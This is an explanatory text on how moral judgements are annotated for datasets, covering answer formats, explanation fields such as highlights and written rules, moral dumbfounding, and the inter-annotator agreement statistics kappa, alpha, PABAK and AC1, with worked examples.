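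Instead of rating acts on the scale, annotators can say which of two acts is worse, and they can often do this even when they would rate both acts a 2. But comparisons don't record how bad either act is, so the worse of two murders looks the same in the data as the worse of two harmless jokes. Comparing every pair also takes many judgements, 4,950 for 100 acts.

The order in which people judge two acts also affects their answers. *Reluctance to Downplay* describes seven experiments with 6,075 American adults. People who judged the lesser wrong first readily condemned the greater one more strongly. Those who judged the greater wrong first often condemned the lesser one just as strongly, apparently because calling it less bad could look like making excuses for it. Researchers can at least detect this effect by showing each pair in both orders to different annotators. The same reluctance could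 affect ratings when a minor offence comes straight after a serious one.

Some researchers use verdicts that an online community has already given. On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", people describe a conflict and readers decide whether the poster, the other person, both or neither behaved badly, or say that they need more information. Scruples, a dataset of these posts, records how many votes each verdict received. A large number of votes can show the extent of disagreement far better than the labels of three annotators can.

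However, these votes assign blame between two people, so an author may be judged leniently because the other person behaved worse. Readers choose which posts to judge, hear only one side of the story and can see earlier comments. A 90% verdict may therefore partly reflect an early, persuasive comment, and it doesn't mean that 90% of people in general would agree.

### Separate fields in Social Chemistry 101

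Forbes and colleagues avoided asking one question to do all this work. For Social Chemistry 101, crowdworkers wrote between one and five rules of thumb per situation. Each rule had to make sense on its own and join a judgement to an action, as the rule about the blender does. This produced about 292,000 rules, which can also serve as explanations. Workers then broke the rules down along 12 dimensions, for a total of more than 4.5 million labels and short texts. The main fields are these:

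| Field | What the annotator records |
|---|---|
| Kind of rule | Morality, social norm, advice or plain description |
| Moral foundation | Care, fairness, loyalty, authority or purity |
| Judgement | How good or bad the action is, on five levels |
| Legality | Legal, illegal or tolerated |
| Cultural pressure | From strong pressure against the action to strong pressure for it |
| Anticipated agreement | Under 1%, about 5–25%, about 50%, about 75–90% or over 99% of people |

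Other fields record whom the rule concerns and whether that person actually does the action. These are needed because a worker can write a rule about something that nobody in the situation did, or about someone other than the narrator. For "I told my sister that I'd seen her husband with another woman", one worker might sensibly write "It's wrong to cheat on your wife", which is about the husband, and another "It's good to be honest with your family", which is about the narrator.

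Even with these fields, a negative rule doesn't always mean that people will judge the situation negatively. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) selected 450 situations from Social Chemistry in which the rule was negative and applied to the person acting. They asked 871 new participants to judge them, with at least three people per situation. Participants rated 78% of the situations socially inappropriate and 73% morally wrong. One of the situations is "James wears his friend's and brother's underwear", which many people would find distasteful without thinking that James had wronged anyone.

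In the field for anticipated agreement, annotators estimate how many people would share a judgement. A forecast of 50% doesn't mean that the annotators themselves were evenly split, because they might all think an act is fine and also agree that it divides the public.

To make the forecast, the annotator has to imagine a group of people, which could be her town, her country or the world. She may also overestimate how many others share her opinion, as people commonly do. The field therefore measures what annotators believe about public opinion, and it needs checking before anyone uses it to measure public opinion itself.

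Part of that check would be possible with a subset of Social Chemistry that contains 400 rules, 100 from each of four sources. Fifty annotators labelled every rule, which is enough to compare forecasts with the spread of judgements among the annotators, although crowdworkers are not the general public. The public release doesn't describe these annotators. For *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025), researchers had to ask the dataset's creators for the annotators' gender, age and income.

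Cultural pressure is also hard to judge without knowing who is watching. Rai and colleagues asked how observers would respond to each violation. Participants chose direct confrontation 35% of the time for family and close friends but 8% for strangers, and they chose doing nothing 22% and 60% of the time, respectively. The researchers asked separately what observers *would* do and what they *should* do. Participants expected gossip but did not endorse it, and a single question about "the likely reaction" would not show this difference.

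### How much the item has to tell

No answer format can make up for a missing fact that would change the verdict. Malle gives the example of a father who hurts his daughter, which sounds wrong until the reader learns that he is pulling sea urchin spines out of her foot. When an item leaves out the reason for an act, annotators tend to supply their own. If one annotator imagines a cruel father and another a careful one, their ratings will differ even if they share the same moral views.

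The relationship between the people involved may matter as well, though the evidence is mixed. Kupfer and colleagues cite studies in which people judged the same misdeed as less wrong when a friend or relative committed it. Malle cites an experiment about the theft of $1,000 worth of clothing by the participant's mother, a classmate or a foreigner. The thief's closeness to the participant changed how bad the theft seemed, but not how wrong it seemed. Gender seems to matter less. Rai and colleagues wrote a male and a female version of each scenario and found no robust difference in the reactions people expected.

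An item about a possible violation should usually say what the person did, whether they meant to, why they did it and what they could have foreseen. If the form asks about blame, the item should also say what happened as a result. Further details can influence the judgement. For example, mentioning that a thief's children were hungry suggests an excuse. Researchers who annotate existing posts can't add facts, but they can offer "it depends on something the text doesn't say" as a separate answer, so that annotators don't have to express it as a rating of 3.

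## What do explanation fields add?

An annotator who rates the flatmate's behaviour 3 out of 5 may think that reading the letters was a minor wrong, or she may suspect that the two flatmates had an arrangement about the post. An explanation field lets her record which. It can take several forms, shown here with invented entries about the flatmate:

| Form | Example entry | What a later reader can check |
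|---|---|---|
| Free text | "Maybe they'd agreed he would open the post." | Whether the annotator misread the item or assumed a missing fact |
| Stated rule | "It's wrong to read other people's letters." | Which standard the annotator applied, and whether she applies it to similar items |
| Highlighted words | "read my letters" | Whether anything in the text supports the label |
| Listed factors | Trust 5, privacy 4, law 1 | How common each reason is across many items |
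| Severity rating | 2 out of 5 | Whether "violation" meant a lapse or an outrage |
| Confidence rating | Not confident | Which labels to reread first |
| Notes on hard cases | "The guide doesn't cover shared post." | Where the annotation guide has a gap |

Severity and confidence ratings only qualify a label, so they are explanations in a loose sense. Free text and stated rules carry the most information, but someone has to read them to find out whether two annotators gave the same reason. Factors chosen from a list are easy to count, but the list may prompt annotators to endorse a reason that hadn't occurred to them, and it leaves out any reason the designers didn't think of.

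Highlighting works badly when the reason isn't in the text. An annotator who thinks the flatmate had permission, or who sees nothing wrong, has no words to mark. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023), a study of highlighted explanations for non-moral labels, dropped neutral sentences from its sentiment data for a similar reason.

In that study, annotators also highlighted words to justify labels they had chosen themselves, whereas annotators are usually given the correct label and asked to find words that support it. The difference matters a lot for moral data because someone who is told that the answer is "betrayal" can usually find a phrase that fits, but the phrase won't show how anyone reached that answer.

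### Highlighted words in hate speech

*MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas and colleagues, 2025) collected highlights for 3,000 tweets, about half of them hate speech. The tweets were in Portuguese (1,067), English (704), Italian (621) and Persian (608). Unlike the Reddit project, which Jackson Trager also led, it uses the five older foundations and keeps virtues and vices separate.

Annotators first decided whether a tweet expressed any moral sentiment. If it did, they chose one to three of the ten labels, starting with the most prominent, and highlighted the words that had guided each choice. The guidelines define each highlighted span as the smallest word or phrase that conveys the moral sentiment. The explanation for one label can contain several spans.

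Trager and colleagues also encouraged annotators not to use the same words to explain two labels. This keeps the explanations distinct but can make them artificial. In the invented tweet "He stole from his own brother", the phrase "stole from his own brother" supports both cheating and betrayal. An annotator following the advice might mark "stole" for cheating and "his own brother" for betrayal, and a later reader would think the annotator had two separate reasons.

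Only the Portuguese tweets had two annotators, one from São Paulo and one from Minas Gerais. Their agreement on the labels (Cohen's kappa) was between 0.61 and 0.80 for care, harm, fairness, cheating, betrayal, authority and purity. It was above 0.80 for loyalty, subversion, degradation and "non-moral". These are high scores for moral labels, but they were measured after the annotators had cleared up some misunderstandings of the task in a round of discussion, so they don't show how well two people would agree if they worked separately throughout.

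Comparing highlights requires a different measure, because annotators can choose any set of words. Trager and colleagues used Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of words that both annotators marked by the number that at least one of them marked:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap is 1 if the two annotators marked exactly the same words and 0 if they had none in common. Suppose two annotators read "My brother sold Grandma's ring behind my back and lied about it", and both choose "betrayal". The first marks six words, "sold Grandma's ring behind my back". The second marks four, "behind my back" and "lied". They marked seven different words in total, three of them in common, so the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. Their labels match, but the first annotator seems to object to the sale and the second to the deceit.

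Now suppose that the first annotator marks only "lied" and the second marks "lied about it". They plainly have the same reason, but their overlap is 1/3, or 0.33, which is lower than before. A middling Jaccard score can mean that annotators had different reasons or that they started or ended the same phrase at different words, and the only way to tell is to read the spans.

The Portuguese annotators' average overlap was 0.590 for the words behind the first label, 0.632 for the second and 0.551 for the third. The paper also gives an unexplained overall figure of 0.631, which is higher than the average of the three (0.591). A measure of similarity in meaning gave scores of about 0.9, but two phrases from the same short tweet are likely to be close in meaning anyway.

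For the other three languages, which make up nearly two-thirds of the tweets, a single annotator supplied all the moral labels and highlights. Trager and colleagues relied on continuing discussions between annotators and researchers to check this work. In these discussions, annotators reported difficulty separating the virtue from the vice within one foundation. Such discussions can catch mistakes and improve the guide, but they can't show whether another Persian speaker would have marked the same words.

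A larger dataset uses the same method. For *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales*, Vargas, Trager and colleagues (2026) had two annotators add moral labels and highlights to 7,000 Brazilian Instagram comments. Kappa was 0.811 for the first label, 0.671 for the second and 0.612 for the third. Part of the drop may come from comparing labels by position. If one annotator lists cheating and then harm, and the other lists harm and then cheating, they have chosen the same labels but are counted as disagreeing on both.

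The first annotator's highlights serve as the answer key. Vargas and colleagues used them to train models to give more weight to the marked words. The models' own highlights became more like the annotator's, but their accuracy at detecting hate speech rose by only 0.04 percentage points. The highlights may still help someone check a model's decisions, as long as that person remembers that they record one annotator's reasons.

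### Rules for a chatbot's reply

A highlighted phrase doesn't show which moral standard it violates. For the Moral Integrity Corpus, Ziems and colleagues asked annotators to write that standard as a rule of thumb, an approach adapted from Social Chemistry 101. Three annotators read each chatbot exchange and independently wrote one rule each. The corpus has about 38,000 exchanges and 99,000 distinct rules.

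As in Social Chemistry, a rule had to judge an action and make sense on its own. When a chatbot said it would kill the love of its life for $1 million, "It is wrong to kill someone" was an acceptable rule and "$1 million is a lot of money" was not. In another exchange, a villain ordered the chatbot to kill one of its parents or lose both, and the chatbot replied that it would laugh. Annotators could write "It is wrong to laugh at your parents' death", but not "It is wrong to be insensitive", which is too vague, or "It is wrong to laugh like that", which makes no sense without the exchange.

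After classifying the rule by moral foundation and answering the other questions about it, annotators wrote a better reply that was neutral or followed their rule. This reply is a useful check because it shows how the annotator thinks the rule applies. If an annotator writes "Breaking the law is wrong" about the chatbot that smokes marijuana, and then changes its reply to "I only smoke where it's legal", a reader can see that the annotator objects to breaking the law rather than to using marijuana.

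The rules weren't always good, even though the workers had passed a test and received feedback. Ziems and colleagues had a sample of 200 rules assessed by other workers, who judged them well formed 83% of the time and rated their relevance to the reply 4.03 out of 5 on average.

To measure agreement, three new annotators answered the same questions about each rule, which someone else had written. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, which reflects agreement between individual answers, and an intraclass correlation, which here estimates how reliable the answers are when averaged across several people.

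| Question about the rule | Alpha | Reliability of averages |
|---|---|---|
| Is it about loyalty? | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Is it about care? | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Is it about liberty? | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| Is it about fairness? | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Does the reply agree with it? | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| Is it about authority? | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Is it about purity? | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| How bad is it to break it? | 0.12 | 0.62 |
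| How many people would accept it? | 0.10 | 0.49 |

Ziems and colleagues describe the second column of scores as fair to moderate. They expected low alphas for severity and consensus because people use five-point scales differently. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain the low alphas for the foundations, which annotators either selected or didn't. Even with the reason written out as a one-sentence rule, annotators often disagreed about what kind of moral concern it expressed.

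None of these scores compares the three rules that annotators wrote for the same reply, although that comparison would show whether they had the same objection. It would also take a lot of work, because the wording of two rules doesn't reliably show whether they mean the same thing. "Don't break the law" and "You should obey the law" are worded differently but mean the same thing. "It's wrong to take drugs" closely resembles "It's wrong to take illegal drugs", but only the first applies to legal drugs.

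### Choosing an action and rating the reasons

In *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*, Kumar and Jurgens (2025) combined free text with listed factors. Their dataset, UniMoral, covers Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. A language model wrote some of the scenarios by imitating 16 dilemmas from psychology, and the others came from Reddit. In one scenario, a police officer called Kevin has orders to arrest his cousin for a serious crime, but the evidence is weak.

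Annotators chose one of two actions, such as making the arrest or investigating further, and explained their choice and its consequence in their own words. They rated from 1 to 5 how much each of eight factors had contributed: emotions, morality, culture, responsibilities, relationships, law, politeness and sacred values. They also rated how well the action fitted four ethical principles: following rules, doing good for the majority, respecting rights and acting with good character.

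The ratings can distinguish annotators who make the same choice for different reasons. Two annotators might both want Kevin to investigate further, one because the law requires better evidence and the other because the suspect is family. The first might rate law 5 and relationships 1, and the second might do the reverse.

The averages are hard to interpret. "Morality" was the highest-rated factor in all six languages, which does little to explain why people made a moral choice. Arabic and Hindi speakers rated every factor above 3 on average, while English, Chinese and Russian speakers rated culture about 2.2. Culture may have mattered more to the Arabic and Hindi speakers, or they may just have given higher ratings overall.

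The answer key keeps only the factor that an annotator rated highest. If several tie, a model scores a point for naming any of them, so if an annotator rates all eight factors 4, any of the eight counts as correct.

Kumar and Jurgens had three annotators per scenario in each language but report no agreement score for either the choices or the reasons. They report that annotators chose the first action between 53% and 57% of the time, depending on the language, and take this near-even split as a sign that preferences varied. The split isn't good evidence of that, because it would also be even if everyone agreed about every scenario and the preferred action came first in half of them.

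### The same label for different reasons

The best measurement of how often a label hides a change of reason comes from a study that was not about morality. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) had annotators judge whether a sentence followed from a written description and, separately, from an image, and explain each answer. It then compared 850 pairs of explanations, each pair by the same person, for 170 items on which the pattern of disagreement had changed between text and image.

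In 234 pairs the annotator kept both the label and roughly the same reason. In another 157 she kept the label but changed the reason, which a comparison of labels alone would have missed. The reason therefore changed in about 40% of the pairs where the label stayed the same and the reasons were clear enough to compare. This figure probably overstates how common such changes are, since the researchers chose items on which answers had shifted and the evidence really was different.

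Annotators can give the same moral label for different reasons, which the label doesn't show. This matters when someone applies the labels to new cases. Suppose two annotators say it is wrong to read a flatmate's letters, one because it betrays his trust and the other because letters are private. They may well disagree about whether it is wrong for a stranger who finds the letters on a train to read them.

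Explanations also help to find plain misreadings. If an annotator writes that the flatmate "shouldn't have thrown the letters away", a reader can tell that her label is for a different event. Discussion among the Portuguese annotators raised agreement on both labels and highlights. This suggests that comparing explanations can reveal such problems, though the discussion might have helped even without explanations.

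### Reasons composed after the verdict

All this assumes that annotators' stated reasons are related to their labels. Jonathan Haidt and colleagues cast doubt on that in an unpublished but influential study of students at the University of Virginia. According to *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, the researchers expected the students to weigh arguments when judging a story about a man who could save his wife's life by stealing. They expected firm reactions that the students couldn't justify when the students judged stories about incest and cannibalism, and when they were asked to drink juice that had touched a sterilised cockroach and to sign away their souls.

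The best-known story is about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people say this was wrong but struggle to say why, which Haidt called moral dumbfounding. According to *Stranger than Fiction*, some of them argue that it would ruin the siblings' relationship, which contradicts the story.

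*Just wrong?* sets out the usual interpretation, that people reach a verdict by quick intuition and look for reasons afterwards. *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review, similarly concludes that moral judgements can bias people's later reasoning, even about matters in which they have no personal stake.

Critics have offered less damaging explanations of dumbfounding. Edward Royzman and colleagues argued in 2015 that many participants don't believe the incest will be harmless. If so, "it will ruin their relationship" is a sincere reason, and the participants only look dumbfounded because the experimenter refuses to count it. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* proposes instead that people learn that taboo acts are wrong without ever discussing why, so they have a stable verdict but little practice in defending it.

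Either account would make dumbfounding less of a problem for most annotation. People argue about theft, lies and broken promises all the time and have reasons ready. The risk is greatest for purity violations, where an annotator may feel sure of the label and then write "it could spread disease" because the form requires a reason. A dataset full of such entries would make it seem that people condemn these acts for the harm they do, which psychologists dispute. An option for "it just seems wrong to me" would reduce the pressure to invent a reason.

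A reason that an annotator composes afterwards still shows how she understood the item and what she is willing to defend, but it can't be assumed to have caused her label. Researchers could test whether it did by changing the fact she relied on. If she says the flatmate did wrong because people who live together must trust each other, they could show her a version in which a stranger reads the letters. If her rating stays the same, trust between flatmates probably had little influence on it.

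### Does asking for reasons change the labels?

Having to give a reason might make annotators more careful, or it might push them towards the answer that is easiest to defend. No published experiment appears to have tested this on moral labels by asking some annotators for reasons and others for labels alone.

The closest evidence comes from *ER-Test* (2022), a study of how explanations affect language models. Crowdworkers labeled non-moral items, and some also highlighted the words behind their labels. Kappa was 0.70 for those who highlighted and 0.74 for those who didn't. The gap is too small to show that highlighting reduces agreement, but there is no sign that it improves agreement. Workers received $0.25 per item for a label and $0.35 for a label with highlights. The researchers based these rates on rough guesses about how long the work would take, so they only roughly indicate the cost.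 In *Closing the Loop* (2023), annotators were instead shown explanations written by a language model. They then agreed more about which social media posts were sponsored, perhaps because they were all getting similar hints.

Filling in a long form for moral items can take much more work than marking a few highlights. Kumar and Jurgens found their form so demanding that they gave each annotator only seven scenarios. In a short version, which asked only for the choice of action, each annotator handled thirty. To cover more scenarios, Kumar and Jurgens used different ones in each version, so comparing the choices doesn't show whether giving reasons changes people's answers.

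A proper test would randomly assign annotators to give a label alone, a label followed by a reason, or a reason followed by a label. The order may matter, and existing datasets differ on it. Trager and colleagues' annotators chose a moral label and then looked for the words that supported it, while those in the Moral Integrity Corpus had to write a rule before they said whether the chatbot had broken it.

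## How is agreement measured, and what do the scores mean?

Two people can have different ideas of what a purity violation is and still give most posts the same label, because most posts have nothing to do with purity. Several scores try to correct for this easy agreement, but they do so in different ways, so 0.6 on one score may mean much better or worse agreement than 0.6 on another.

### Raw agreement and kappa

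Raw agreement between two annotators is the share of items to which they give the same label. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives two reasons not to compare it between datasets. First, agreement by chance depends on the number of labels. Two people who choose at random, with every label equally likely, agree half the time when there are two labels but only a third of the time when there are three. Second, agreement by chance depends on how common each label is. If two annotators each call a random 95% of posts "not purity" without reading them, they will agree on about 90.5% of the posts (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05).

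Cohen's kappa, the usual score for two annotators who label the same items, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

Aₒ is the raw agreement. Aₑ is the agreement we'd expect if each annotator used every label as often as they actually did but assigned the labels without looking at the items. To calculate it, multiply the two annotators' rates for each label and add the results:

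Aₑ = Σ p₁(k) × p₂(k)

Here p₁(k) is the share of items that the first annotator labels k. Suppose one annotator marks 30 of 100 posts as violations, the other marks 40, and they agree on 70 posts. Expected agreement is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35. The annotators achieved about a third of the possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa is negative if they agree less often than chance predicts.

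### More annotators, missing labels and graded scales

Most moral datasets have at least three annotators per item, and they often aren't the same three each time. Fleiss' kappa handles this as long as every item has the same number of labels. It uses the same formula as Cohen's kappa but calculates both kinds of agreement differently. For each item, observed agreement is the share of pairs of annotators who agree:

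Aᵢ = Σ nᵢₖ(nᵢₖ − 1) / n(n − 1)

where n is the number of annotators and nᵢₖ is how many of them gave item i the label k. If two annotators choose betrayal and one chooses harm, only one of the three pairs agrees, so the item scores 1/3. Aₒ is the average over all items. For expected agreement, Fleiss' kappa pools everyone's labels and adds up the squares of the overall rates: Aₑ = Σ p(k)².

Cohen's kappa describes agreement between two particular people, including any difference in how readily they use a label, while Fleiss' kappa pools the annotators and describes agreement between any two of them. Artstein and Poesio recommend pooling when researchers want to know whether other annotators with the same guide would produce the same labels. Researchers usually want to know this when several people label a small sample and one person labels each of the remaining items. The choice rarely matters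 much, and in a study with 18 annotators the two approaches gave practically identical results.

Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines it in terms of disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average distance between labels that different annotators gave to the same item. Dₑ is the average distance between any two labels in the data, whichever items they belong to. Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, so it suits projects in which people skip items or leave early. For unordered categories, every mismatch has a distance of 1, and alpha is nearly the same as Fleiss' kappa.

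On a graded scale, researchers can calculate alpha so that larger differences between ratings count as greater disagreement. Suppose two annotators rate four acts for acceptability from 1 to 5. One gives 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the other gives 2, 2, 5 and 5. They agree exactly on only two acts, so alpha is 0.36 if every mismatch counts equally. If disagreement is measured by the squared difference between ratings, alpha is 0.91, because the two annotators' ratings of each act differ by at most one point, while ratings across the acts span the whole scale. Using squared differences assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, which is doubtful for a scale of wrongness. A measure based only on the order of the ratings avoids this assumption. For two annotators, weighted kappa also gives partial credit for ratings that are close but not identical.

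Intraclass correlations, which Ziems and colleagues reported for averaged answers, estimate how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between items. Averages are more reliable than single ratings because annotators' individual quirks partly cancel out. If single ratings have a reliability of 0.30, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.56. James (2026) explains in *Counting on Consensus* that an ordinary correlation is a poor substitute because it can be perfect even if one annotator always rates acts two points higher than the other.

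### When the label is rare

Suppose two annotators label 1,000 posts for purity. Each marks 50 posts, but they share only 15. In a different set of 1,000 posts, each marks 400 and they share 365. In both cases they disagree about 70 posts.

| | Rare label | Common label |
|---|---|---|
| Both annotators mark purity | 15 | 365 |
| Only one marks it | 70 | 70 |
| Neither marks it | 915 | 565 |
| Raw agreement | 0.93 | 0.93 |
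| Expected agreement | 0.905 | 0.52 |
| Kappa | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| PABAK | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Agreement on positive cases | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| Agreement on negative cases | 0.96 | 0.94 |

PABAK, or prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, sets expected agreement at one half however common the label is. With two labels, this gives:

PABAK = (Aₒ − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 2Aₒ − 1

The last two rows use formulas that de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013) recommend in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen’s κ*. If both annotators mark *a* items, neither marks *d*, and exactly one marks *b* + *c*, then:

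- **Agreement on positive cases:** 2a / (2a + b + c)
- **Agreement on negative cases:** 2d / (2d + b + c)

For the rare label, purity, agreement on positive cases is 30 / 100, so when one annotator marks a post for purity, the other has also marked it only 30% of the time. Anyone collecting purity violations needs to know this, and it can't be seen from the raw agreement of 0.93 or the PABAK of 0.86.

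### Is kappa too harsh, or PABAK too kind?

People often call it a paradox that kappa can be so low when raw agreement is so high. Artstein and Poesio think the low score is justified. If nearly every post belongs in one category, annotators can agree on most of them without being able to recognise the other category, so a test of reliability should look at the rare one. They show that kappa roughly does this. Let δ be the share of posts that both annotators mark and ε half the share on which they disagree. If the two annotators mark equally many posts, then:

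κ = δ / (δ + ε) − ε / (1 − δ − ε)

The first fraction equals agreement on positive cases, and the second is small when the label is rare. In the purity example, the result is 0.30 − 0.04 = 0.26.

De Vet and colleagues object that kappa depends on the make-up of the sample as well as the annotators' performance. They compare this to weighing people on scales that can be wrong by half a kilogram, where the same error matters little for telling adults apart but a lot for newborn babies. In their main example, two rheumatologists agree on 38 of 46 pairs of X-rays in each of two situations, but kappa is 0.45 when they saw joint damage progressing in 80% of patients and 0.63 when they saw it in 37%. A doctor can't tell from either kappa whether a colleague would give the same diagnosis.

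The objection is stronger if the annotators' skill stays the same. Suppose each post either does or doesn't express a purity concern, and two annotators each catch 80% of the posts that do and wrongly mark 4% of those that don't, making their errors independently. If 5% of posts express the concern, their raw agreement is 0.91, PABAK is 0.82 and kappa is 0.38. If 40% do, the same annotators' raw agreement falls to 0.83 and PABAK to 0.65, while kappa rises to 0.61.

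Hoover and colleagues report PABAK alongside Fleiss' kappa for their tweets because kappa is hard to interpret when few tweets have a given moral label. They conclude from PABAK that agreement is "reasonably high". Trager and colleagues use PABAK on Reddit comments for the same reason. A large gap between PABAK and kappa shows that the label is rare or that some annotators use it more readily than others.

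But with two labels, PABAK is raw agreement on a different scale, so it can't correct for a label being rare. Suppose one annotator marks 50 of the 1,000 posts for purity and the other, who never reads the posts, marks none. They agree on 950 posts, so PABAK is 0.90, higher than the 0.86 for the two annotators who both tried to find purity violations. Kappa is 0, because the second annotator's labels contain no information about which posts concern purity.

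The version of this correction for any number of labels, known as S, assumes that every category is equally likely, so expected agreement is one divided by the number of categories. As Artstein and Poesio point out, researchers can therefore raise the score by adding categories that nobody uses. Raw agreement of 0.70 gives an S of 0.40 with two categories and 0.67 with ten.

Researchers often propose Gwet's AC1 as another alternative for rare labels. For two labels, it sets expected agreement at 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of items that annotators mark. This makes expected agreement *smaller* as a label becomes rarer, and AC1 is 0.92 for the rare purity label but 0.87 for the common one. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of harms from AI, reported AC1 because kappa sometimes fell to 0.000 despite high raw agreement, which happened where one annotator had given every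 item the same label. A zero seems harsh if nearly all the items deserved that label, but such a sample can't show whether the annotator would have recognised an exception.

Kappa seems the safer of these scores for a rare moral label, because it stays close to the agreement on positive cases. It should still be reported with the base rate and the agreement on positive and negative cases, which can show whether a low kappa comes from annotators failing to mark the violations that others marked or from a sample in which nearly every item has the same label. Publishing the full table of who marked what is best, because anyone can then calculate every score.

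### Items with several labels

When annotators can choose several categories, they may agree in part, and the score depends on how researchers count partial agreement. Suppose two annotators label a tweet from a list of ten categories, and one chooses "betrayal" and "harm" while the other chooses only "betrayal". They agree on nine out of ten categories if each is treated as a separate yes-or-no question, but they disagree completely if the whole set has to match. Jaccard overlap, the measure used for highlighted words, gives 1/2.

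Hoover and colleagues score each category separately, which shows where annotators disagree most. Combining all the yes-or-no answers into a single score can be very misleading, because most of the answers are "no". If two annotators each choose exactly one of ten categories for every tweet, but never the same one, they still agree on eight of the ten answers. Their combined PABAK would be 0.60 and their combined kappa −0.11, although they never agreed about what a tweet expressed.

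Researchers who want one score can use alpha with a distance between sets, such as one minus the Jaccard overlap. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* page offers software for a version of alpha designed for items with several labels. Artstein and Poesio warn that several ways of measuring the distance between two sets are reasonable, and that each gives a different alpha for the same data. A paper that reports such an alpha therefore needs to state which distance it used.

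### How much a small sample can tell

Researchers often measure agreement on a small part of a dataset, so the score is an estimate. A common approximation for kappa's standard error with n items is:

SE = √(Aₒ(1 − Aₒ) / n) / (1 − Aₑ)

The true value should lie within roughly two standard errors of the estimate about 95% of the time. For a sample of 100 posts with the same rates as in the purity example, the interval for the common label runs from 0.75 to 0.96. For the rare label it runs from −0.26 to 0.79, which ranges from worse than chance to quite good. Even with 1,000 posts, the interval for the rare label is 0.10 to 0.43.

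The sample of 100 tells us little because each annotator marks only about five posts for purity. If both mark one of the same posts, kappa is 0.16, and if they have two in common, it is 0.37. The approximation is also unreliable with so few cases. Bootstrapping is a better method. A computer draws thousands of new samples from the labelled items, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the score each time.

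Similar problems arise with real data even when the label is common. In *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026), two annotators labelled the same 40 articles and had a kappa of 0.47 (interval 0.16 to 0.73). Combining all three pairs of annotators, 120 articles in total, gave a kappa of 0.74 (interval 0.60 to 0.85).

Krippendorff recommends a sample large enough for each category to produce at least five agreements by chance. This requires 32 posts for a label that each annotator gives to 40% of posts, and 2,000 for a label that each gives to 5%.

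To avoid reading so many irrelevant posts, researchers can select ones that are likely to have moral content. For each topic, Hoover and colleagues chose the 500 tweets whose wording seemed most closely related to each virtue and vice, and added 500 with less extreme scores. This gives annotators more violations to label, but Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens warn in *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies* that non-random sampling can substantially bias estimates of agreement. We can't infer from such a sample how well the same annotators would agree on ordinary tweets, where moral labels are rarer and the borderline cases may be different.

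The formulas also assume that annotators work independently, so discussion before they record their labels can inflate the score.

### What counts as a good score?

Researchers still describe kappa scores with labels that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977. Scores up to 0.20 are "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and above that "almost perfect". Krippendorff's standard is stricter. He treated 0.80 as good reliability and allowed only tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.80, and he later called even 0.80 "a pretty low standard". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that researchers generally accept values above 0.6. A kappa of 0.65 is therefore "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale and acceptable by the 0.6 threshold, but too low for even a tentative conclusion by Krippendorff's standard.

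None of these cut-offs is based on evidence that labels become trustworthy at a particular score. Landis and Koch admitted that their divisions were arbitrary, and Artstein and Poesio call deciding on an adequate level "little more than a black art". The cut-offs also don't adjust for base rates. The annotators in the purity example disagree on 70 of every 1,000 posts for each label, yet their agreement counts as "fair" on the rare label and "almost perfect" on the common one.

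Labels can pass a cut-off for agreement and still be poor for training a model. Artstein and Poesio describe simulations by Dennis Reidsma and Jean Carletta in which agreement scores were a poor predictor of how well models learned. Models could learn from very noisy labels if the errors were random, but they did worse on labels with high agreement if the remaining disagreements followed a pattern that a model could learn. For example, a model might learn one annotator's habit of marking every insult to a politician as subversion. Researchers should therefore check which items annotators disagree about, as well as how many.

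The minimum acceptable agreement score depends on what the labels are for. A rough estimate of how often people express moral concerns online can be accurate enough despite many random labelling errors, if the errors cancel out. A filter that removes people's posts needs much more reliable labels for individual items. A minimum score would make no sense when annotators are asked for their own views.

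### Agreeing on the wrong label

No agreement score can show that a label is right. Artstein and Poesio compare annotators who agree on a wrong label to two witnesses who share a prejudice and are both mistaken about what they saw. An annotation guide can also produce agreement by oversimplifying the task. If it told annotators to mark purity whenever a post contains "disgusting", they could reach a kappa of 1 but would wrongly mark "It's disgusting how little nurses are paid" and miss "They buried him in unholy ground".

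Annotators can share a blind spot that the guide didn't cause. Of the 13 students who labelled Hoover and colleagues' tweets, ten described themselves as at least slightly liberal. If they all missed a religious allusion that a conservative churchgoer would recognise, their agreement on "non-moral" would count towards a higher score. Recruiting more students like them would make the estimate of agreement more precise but wouldn't reveal the mistake. To find it, researchers would have to compare the labels with something outside the group, such as the judgement of annotators from other backgrounds or the tweeters' own accounts of what they meant.

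## How consistent are annotators, and what do instructions and training change?

Agreement on moral labels varies a lot with the material and the question. The students who labelled tweets for Hoover and colleagues all used the same guide, but their kappa was 0.64 for loyalty on one topic and 0.06 for betrayal on another. It is harder to say how much training improves agreement, because researchers usually train all their annotators and have no untrained group to compare them with.

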